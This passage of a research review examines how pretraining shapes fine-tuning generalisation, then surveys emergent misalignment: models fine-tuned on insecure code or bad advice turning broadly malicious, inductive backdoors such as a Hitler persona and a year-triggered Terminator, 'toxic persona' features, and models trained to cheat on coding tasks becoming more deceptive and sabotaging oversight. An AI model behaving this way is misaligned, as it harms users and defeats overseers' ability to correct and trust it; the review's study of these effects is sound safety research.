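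They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task, calculating the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. They tested generalisation with questions that combined cities from both groups, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

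Nearly all the models learned the training task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions of the same kind. On questions that combined the groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, even though the models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band. Of the 278 models, 216 failed, scoring no higher than 0.205. Yang and Park set that threshold just above the best score they had seen from models that never learned how the two groups relate.

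Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which models would generalise well. Its correlation with generalisation was −0.41, but the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best generalisers. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with nearly identical loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

Randomness in fine-tuning mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74% of the variance in generalisation across a random sample of 43 models with ten fine-tuning runs each. Yang and Park also paired the starting parameters of each of ten models with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained all 90 combinations. A model's score did not predict how well its starting parameters would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting parameters. Good generalisation seems to depend on the combination,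 so a developer may not be able to get it by reusing the starting parameters of a model that generalised well.

### Giving a model a better map

These results show that the seed matters, but not that it matters because it affects the representation. To test this, Yang and Park added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's activations at that city's name, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the combined questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

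So the right geometry is enough for good generalisation. However, these models received a perfect map, and their accuracy fell to chance or below when Yang and Park removed it at test time. Models that build their own maps may differ in other ways that affect generalisation.

Transferring a map from one trained model to another is a more realistic test. Yang and Park chose one of the best models as a teacher and two poor ones as recipients. They first continued pretraining each recipient with a penalty on the distance between its fifth-layer activations and the teacher's:

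penalty = ‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with the penalty still in place. For comparison, they trained the recipients to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities instead.

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying its representation before fine-tuning only | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
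| Copying its representation before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying behaviour made the recipients' outputs more like the teacher's, but it didn't help them generalise. This fits Nielsen and colleagues' proof that models with very similar outputs can have different representations. The result also suggests testing a base model's outputs can miss properties that matter for fine-tuning.

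The third row suggests that the pretrained representation alone does not determine generalisation. When it was copied before fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared unless the teacher's representation kept constraining the recipient. Yang and Park suggest that ordinary fine-tuning reshapes a representation whether or not the task requires it. Consistent with this, models that generalised well tended to change their parameters less during fine-tuning (r = −0.40).

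They also fine-tuned all 278 models with a penalty on changing each model's fifth-layer activations, so models with poor maps could no longer learn the task by reshaping them. Accuracy on the kind of question used in training now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and it predicted generalisation better than before. When Yang and Park used 274 different models as teachers for one recipient, the recipient's score also correlated with the teacher's score under this restricted fine-tuning (r = 0.70). But in a smaller test with 29 teachers, the recipient's gains didn't rise with the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21). So teachers pass on something slightly different from what produced the original range of 0.07 to 0.50.

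Some gaps left by pretraining were hard to repair later. Yang and Park pretrained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold. Adding the missing relations after pretraining didn't help in any of 25 further runs. Copying the representation of a teacher model trained on both groups together raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32.

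### From a synthetic world to language models

Yang and Park repeated the transfer experiment with Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, each of which has ten public versions with different seeds. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text gave each person's city and each city's country. For 240 of the people, it also included the question of which country the person lived in, along with the answer. The models were then tested on this question for the other 160 people, where guessing would be right 5% of the time.

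After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. In the weakest small model, copying a stronger model's representation at the tenth of 12 layers raised accuracy from 0.222 to 0.403, while a control that held the model close to its own original representation reached 0.256. In the larger models, copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one model's accuracy from 0.278 to at least 0.47 and another's from 0.370 to at least 0.48. In 22 of the 24 settings tested at these layers, every run that copied another model beat every control run.

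The replication has weaknesses. Yang and Park chose the successful settings after an earlier attempt on the larger model, with earlier layers and a stronger penalty, did no better than the control. They also report each run's best score across repeated evaluations. One of the two larger teachers had scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, about as low as any of the ten, yet copying from it still helped. The experiment therefore supports the claim that representations influence generalisation, but it doesn't show that differences in the Pythia seeds' original representations explain why some seeds generalise better than others.

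Together, the experiments are good evidence that the structure built in pretraining influences learning, since changing the representation changed how the models generalised. They also count against convergence on a single map, since models with the same design and data formed visibly different ones.

It is unclear how far this extends to large models. A model with six layers and 128-dimensional vectors may be too small to find the best map reliably, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase with model size. The result is compatible with the agreement that Shi and colleagues found between Pythia models with different seeds, because two models can represent the same captions as similar and still differ in how easily they combine two facts.

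Yang and Park also could not reliably predict a model's success by inspecting its representation. Simple measures of the map's geometry correlated with generalisation at 0.16 at most. Probing the representation for the answer to the angle task before any fine-tuning predicted success better, but the top tenth of models by this measure included only seven of the 15 best.

### Can a probe predict which facts will generalise?

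Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, had more success with prediction, in 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They built new facts out of ones the models might already know, such as which continent a place is in. They gave each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on statements such as that the emblem of Paris in a novel shows a crab. The model never saw the rule that the continent determines the animal. They tested whether a model that learned that Paris has the crab would also give the crab to Munich.

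They did this with 70 relations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's representation of the place. The probe first reduced each representation to 16 numbers, and they used cross-validation to test it only on places it hadn't been trained on. They fixed these settings in advance and did not use any of the final test places for the probe.

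In every model, relations that the probe could read better also generalised better, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. Every model had perfect accuracy on the places it was fine-tuned on, so the differences in generalisation don't come from failing to learn the examples. Mehri and Schütze also controlled for four other explanations: how well the model could already produce the original fact, how many possible answers there were, how many examples it learned from, and how often the places or other subjects occur in a large text collection. With all four controls, the correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82.

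The ability to state a fact correlated less strongly with generalisation, at 0.63 to 0.74, and this fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. So a model can state a fact correctly and still fail to generalise from it. The choice of animals as labels made little difference. In the one model where Mehri and Schütze tried labels from 13 other categories, the probe's correlation with generalisation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

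The models' mistakes are further evidence of this. If a model assigns the zebra to Munich, it has in effect put Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled. The model's own top three answers from before fine-tuning accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Still, the probe doesn't explain most of the mistakes.

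The correlation is strong partly because the probe and the fine-tuned model both have to sort the same subjects into the same groups, and some groupings, such as towns by elevation, are probably hard for any learner. Researchers could test whether the result depends on a particular model's structure by using one model's probe to predict how another model generalises. If that worked equally well, the probe would mostly be measuring the difficulty of the relation. A causal test would make a relation easier or harder to read from the model without changing the fine-tuning data, much as Yang and Park changed their models' maps.

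### Facts that a model half knows

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) looked for traces of facts in a model's outputs instead of its representations. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the official codes of medical and biological terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (a loss of coordination). Before fine-tuning, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling. They counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right, even if the model's most likely answer was wrong.

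The model learned facts much faster when it had latent knowledge of them. For 800 medical terms, it took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the terms it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 to learn the rest. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Latent knowledge was still the strongest predictor after controlling for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers and databases. A prior would have this effect, because a hypothesis that starts out more probable needs less evidence to become more probable than the alternatives.

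Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested codes that they left out of fine-tuning. Of 379 such codes that the model initially got wrong, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point during fine-tuning. The rate was about 14 times higher for terms with latent knowledge, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 22 successes (95% confidence interval 4 to 43).

They call this generalisation, but the codes are largely arbitrary, so knowing one helps little in working out another. More likely, fine-tuning made the model better at producing codes it had partly memorised. The gains were also unstable. Of 43 codes the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during fine-tuning, more often when the code was not in the training data. The study is therefore good evidence that pretraining affects how quickly a model learns, but weak evidence about which rule it will apply to new inputs.

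### Sudden switches during pretraining

All these experiments examine models at one stage of pretraining, usually the end. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that nearby checkpoints often generalise differently, which we wouldn't expect if pretraining steadily built up a prior. They tested checkpoints of the OLMo3 and Apertus models, whose developers have released the training data and many intermediate versions.

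Their tests use prompts in which a shallow pattern competes with the real task. One prompt lists arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that follows the pattern gives the next number in the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

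Similar switches occurred in other tests. In one, the model has to follow examples that label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". In another, the prompt gives about 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

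Several simple explanations don't account for the switches. Scores on ordinary tests of sentiment, mathematics and general knowledge were stable over the same period. The switches also appeared in the answer probabilities, so they don't come only from marking each answer right or wrong. A single further training step hardly changed the results, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the switching but didn't remove it. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity in the model, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses. When they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour one mechanism, the model settled on it, which supports their claim about the role of data.

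In the arithmetic test, both rules fit every example in the prompt, but the model's choice between them may depend on how confidently it predicts the examples under each rule, as well as on the prior odds. Suppose a checkpoint is 99.9% confident in the next number of a count and 95% confident in its arithmetic. Over 32 examples, the odds shift towards counting by a factor of (0.999/0.95)³² ≈ 5. If confidence in arithmetic falls to 80%, the factor is about 1,200. A moderate change in one skill could therefore cause a sudden switch between rules while the prior odds stay the same. Researchers could check this by measuring the confidence of neighbouring checkpoints on each rule separately.

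The switches also affect fine-tuning, where this explanation is less natural. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, or on the distances from an unnamed city to other cities, and asked each one to identify the function or city. Success varied sharply between checkpoints, as did emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Training on the same insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less so.

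This matters in practice if the tests can identify good checkpoints. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which did consistently well on their prompts, with one at 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After the same training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that start the model's reply with harmful text, and the later one resisted 21%. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final model. However, this comparison comes from a single pretraining run and a few checkpoints.

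The results make it harder to claim that even a single model has one stable prior. A checkpoint's performance on one dataset was often a poor predictor of its performance on another. For instance, checkpoints' scores with reversed labels on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43. Larger models were more consistent across datasets and followed the real task more often, so scale may make the prior more general, but the 32-billion-parameter model still switched.

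Yang and Park found much more stability in their synthetic world, where the cities' maps appeared early in pretraining and lasted. A model's generalisation at the matched-loss checkpoint correlated at 0.84 with its generalisation at the end. Their training text describes a world with one correct map, whereas web text rewards many shallow patterns that can compete with a general solution. Until we know which case is typical, a developer who wants to predict how a language model will generalise should examine the exact checkpoint that will be fine-tuned rather than rely on another from the same run.

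## Why can training on a narrow task change a model's behaviour everywhere?

A model that learns to write insecure code may also start recommending crimes to people who ask it about something else. The leading explanation is that pretraining leaves a model with representations of many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on one bad habit strengthens a whole character with that habit. This explanation fits a wide range of results, but researchers worked out much of it after seeing them. The fine-tuned models also don't behave like the same character in every context.

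### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code but also gave toxic and malicious answers to ordinary questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear in two controls, one that used secure code and one that presented the insecure code as educational. The educational control is more informative because it kept the flaws and changed only the apparent reason for them.

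Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers didn't. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

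*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o without safety training. But that version had learned to be a helpful assistant, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone contributes.

The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Li and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models, but a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time.

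Some fine-tunes stay narrow. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the data. Only one became significantly misaligned on other topics, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad data. Even mild misalignment required 75% of answers to be insecure for code, but only 25% to be wrong for health advice. Ordinary answers may limit the spread of misalignment because they are evidence against a generally malicious character, or simply because the model sees less bad data.

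Misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the original bad data involved code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, urge caution about such reversals. In their first experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a misaligned Qwen model, which then seemed immune to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the immunity and much of the rapid realignment disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this difference in length affects the realignment data Rao and colleagues made themselves, and doesn't explain away the original misalignment.

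### Old bird names and the wrong Terminator

The same kind of generalisation occurs with traits unrelated to malice. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026).

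In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him on its own, so screening the data for harmful examples would have removed nothing. The model still took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

The third experiment provides the clearest evidence that knowledge from pretraining influences what a model learns. The researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the bad Terminator's goals instead. The training data contained no example of this, so the link between 1984 and a murderous robot must have come from what the model learned about the films in pretraining.

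### Broad traits and narrow rules

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn that it is malicious, or only that it should write flawed code. Both fit the data, so the pretraining prior may determine which it learns. A reader of Schneier's post makes the same point about the bird names, arguing that pretraining text has many nineteenth-century writers but practically none who write as if from that century only when they name birds.

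In the simplest version of this account, fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to different characters the assistant could have. Suppose the model initially assigns 99% to a careful assistant and 1% to a malicious one. A careful assistant puts a security flaw in 1% of its answers, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so two of them raise the probability of malice from 1% to 96%.

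Now suppose the user asks for flawed code. Both characters would provide it, so the answers aren't evidence for or against malice and the odds stay at 99 to 1. This would explain why the educational control had no effect. Developers can also add such requests to the training prompts as a remedy, called inoculation prompting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that models don't become broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

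The Bayesian account has a problem, however, because it may favour a third character who is malicious only when writing code. If this character starts out 1,000 times less probable than the generally malicious one and the two predict the data equally well, it stays 1,000 times less probable. But if each example is just 2% more probable under the narrow character, the two become equally probable after about 350 examples, and the insecure-code dataset has 6,000. An ideal Bayesian would therefore end up with the narrow rule unless the broad character predicts the data almost perfectly. Marks and colleagues also consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as Bayesian updating.

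The account therefore also has to claim that training reaches the broad solution first and then tends to stay there. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue for something like this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to Li and colleagues, the paper finds that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to the training task. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because, if a malicious character already exists in the model, strengthening it immediately makes the bad answers more probable and reduces the training loss.

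Reinforcement learning provides some support. Here the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each one. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in words before it answers, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned in several domains. A score contains much less information than a written example, so the broad trait must be easy for training to find. This result doesn't show what the trait is or where it came from.

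### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the trait with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 that became most active after fine-tuning on bad data, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

The strongest feature was one called the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Some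 of the o3-mini models described morally questionable characters in their reasoning, and one mentioned a "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

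This is good evidence that such features can control misalignment, but weaker evidence that they come from pretraining. A sparse autoencoder trained on pretraining text describes any change in terms of features that occur in that text, so it could miss anything fine-tuning created from scratch. Finding villains in the matching documents also doesn't show that the feature depends on those documents. To test that, researchers would have to pretrain a model without them.

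### Does every fine-tune find the same villain?

If all kinds of bad data strengthen one pre-existing character, different fine-tunes should change a model's activations in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues found this for several datasets by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. The directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

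Li and colleagues point out that these datasets all consisted of people asking for advice. With other formats, the agreement broke down:

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same tastes written as code | −0.12 |

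The effect of removing a direction from the activations also depended on which model the direction came from. The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. So a developer couldn't rely on one direction to suppress misalignment from every source, even within a single base model. Format also mattered, as training on code produced on average about half as many misaligned answers as training on advice with the same content.

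Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each prompt was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, a language model rated how evil the answers were. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

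The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for an evil answer. The insecure code dataset didn't show this tendency, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

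They take the pattern as evidence against a general evil persona, because the correlation between distance and evilness averaged only −0.08 when they told models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them. But results varied widely between models, and in Olmo the correlation was almost the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A persona also doesn't have to appear equally in every conversation. Someone who is cruel at work may be kind at home, and fine-tuning may tie a persona to the kind of prompt it appeared in.

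I think distance and personas answer different questions, and both accounts could be right.

Distance helps predict which prompts will get bad answers, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code would produce answers about wanting to rule the world rather than just make more mistakes.

Other evidence counts against a single consistent villain persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting harmful models described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. A supporter of the persona account could reply that some villains lie about themselves and others mean well, but if the account fits either result, neither is evidence for it.

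### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out the most developed version of the account in February 2026, though they don't claim the idea is new. They claim that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely explain how an AI assistant behaves.

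Their first kind of evidence is how models generalise. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. They apply this reasoning to insecure code, bird names, inoculation prompting and an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

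Researchers also point to behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. Claude models write "our ancestors" when they explain why people crave sugar, and one running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. These cases show that models draw on pretraining text for details about the Assistant. They are weaker evidence about what drives the model's ordinary behaviour. The paperclip example is especially weak on this point because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal.

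The remaining evidence comes from inside the models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after fine-tuning, and features for traits such as sycophancy are active both for characters in stories and for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found an "Assistant axis", a direction that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The direction is also present in base models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals, so it is better evidence of a pretraining origin than the toxic persona feature. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common inherited features are.

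Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the words of a user who tosses a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The model predicted the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model typically gave both sides about equal odds. So later training had changed how the model continued the user's words, not only the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences, but they don't think the evidence can show which explanation is right.

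### Changing what a model reads about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters in the pretraining text, changing how that text portrays AI should change the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The researchers pretrained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

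| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The column for situations not covered is the fairer test, because the model was trained on thousands of documents about situations similar to each of the other questions, and these nearly contained the answers. The good examples worked just as well on uncovered situations, but the bad examples had no effect there, possibly because web text already contains plenty of stories about dangerous AI.

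The researchers then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained earlier on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples also worked when added late. In another comparison after the further training, the rate was 13.2% when the examples had been present throughout and 15.2% when they appeared only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

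These effects are large, but they come from small models, two-option questions and a single training run per condition. The further training also did not include the kind of long reinforcement learning that developers of the strongest models now use.

Pretraining on good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, but this is weaker evidence against the persona account than it may seem. In the example with the careful and malicious assistants, each flawed answer multiplied the odds of malice by 50, so a prior ten times more favourable to the careful assistant would delay the shift to malice by less than one example. If real models behave at all like this, a better prior helps when later training is ambiguous, but not when thousands of examples contradict that prior.

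### Long reinforcement learning

A network can learn to pursue goals without any characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues give the example of programs that started from random parameters and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone. They accept that much longer reinforcement learning could make the persona account less accurate. They report, from impression rather than measurement, that they didn't notice this in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

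In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes personas as collections of correlated tendencies. It also concedes that this account probably fits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Under enough pressure, a model might learn whatever tendencies earn the most reward, whichever character it started from. And when the problems are ones that hardly any human writer could solve, pretraining text contains no character whose answers would earn the reward.

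Wang and colleagues' experiments with o3-mini show that reinforcement learning can still strengthen familiar personas, but those experiments rewarded bad answers directly. When they instead trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active. A persona may have contributed to this behaviour, but someone looking only for openly malicious answers would have missed it. A more direct test would be to follow one model through a long run of reinforcement learning and check at intervals whether the persona features from its base model still control its behaviour.

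### Explanation or redescription?

Saying that traits changed together because of a persona is circular if a persona is just a set of traits that change together. The explanation is informative only if researchers can say which traits belong together before they fine-tune the model.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a small experiment by Fabien Roger, who first trained a model to associate several passwords with one persona. When he then fine-tuned it to produce some of these passwords, it began to produce the others as well. The passwords have no natural connection with one another, so the earlier training must have supplied the link. This is good evidence that training a model on some of a persona's behaviours can bring out others, though the persona here was artificial rather than one learned in pretraining.

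The better-known results have a mixed record as predictions. Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment, since Betley and colleagues found it by accident. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes its own results as hard to predict from the training data alone. Inoculation prompting is closer to a prediction, because the Center on Long-Term Risk says its interest in personas motivated its work on the method. Li and colleagues did predict which prompts would get evil answers from the model before fine-tuning alone, but they used distances rather than personas.

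The clearest advance prediction was that text about AI would influence how AI systems behave. Alex Turner described this possibility in 2025 as self-fulfilling misalignment, and *Alignment Pretraining* later tested it. As predicted, good examples reduced misalignment both before and after further training. Contrary to the prediction, the model that had read extra stories about misaligned AI was less misaligned after the further training than the one that had read ordinary web text. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that a model may need to have learned about bad behaviour before later training can discourage it. If so, the characters a model knows from pretraining influence what it learns next, but a developer can't predict the direction of that influence just by counting good and bad characters.

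## Does shared structure make models easier to align and to check?

Shared structure would help most if separately trained models represented honesty and human values in the same way, and people could use those representations to set a model's goals or monitor its behaviour. There are mathematical reasons to expect different learners to share some concepts, but having a concept doesn't make a model act on it. Probes for truth and deception detect the kind of lie they were trained on nearly perfectly, but often fail on other kinds.

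### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". Most of what happens inside a physical system has no traceable effect on anything far away, and Wentworth thinks human concepts summarise the small part that does. If he is right, a wide range of learners, including ones unlike humans, should arrive at similar concepts.

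Wentworth's earlier post *Alignment By Default* uses trees as an example. A tree's height and shape matter from across a field, but the exact positions of its molecules hardly do, because the random motion of the air drowns out their effects. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it predicts better if it keeps summary information such as height and shape and drops the rest. Wentworth points out that image networks with various designs represent trees with a single neuron or direction, although nobody trained them to.

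### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into theorems. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. The entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. Redundancy therefore means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

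Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and two people each watch 100 different flips of it. Anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing more about one person's flips from the other's, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because a 70% coin gives fewer than 50 heads in 100 flips less than once in 10,000 tries. The exact number of heads one person saw fails redundancy, since the other person can't work it out.

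The main theorem states that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. Let Λ satisfy mediation and R satisfy redundancy, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal R, they can be independent only if R is constant once Λ is known, which means Λ determines R.

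The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions do. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, the remaining uncertainty about R is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Another 1,000 flips would nearly always give the same answer, which leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, mostly from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

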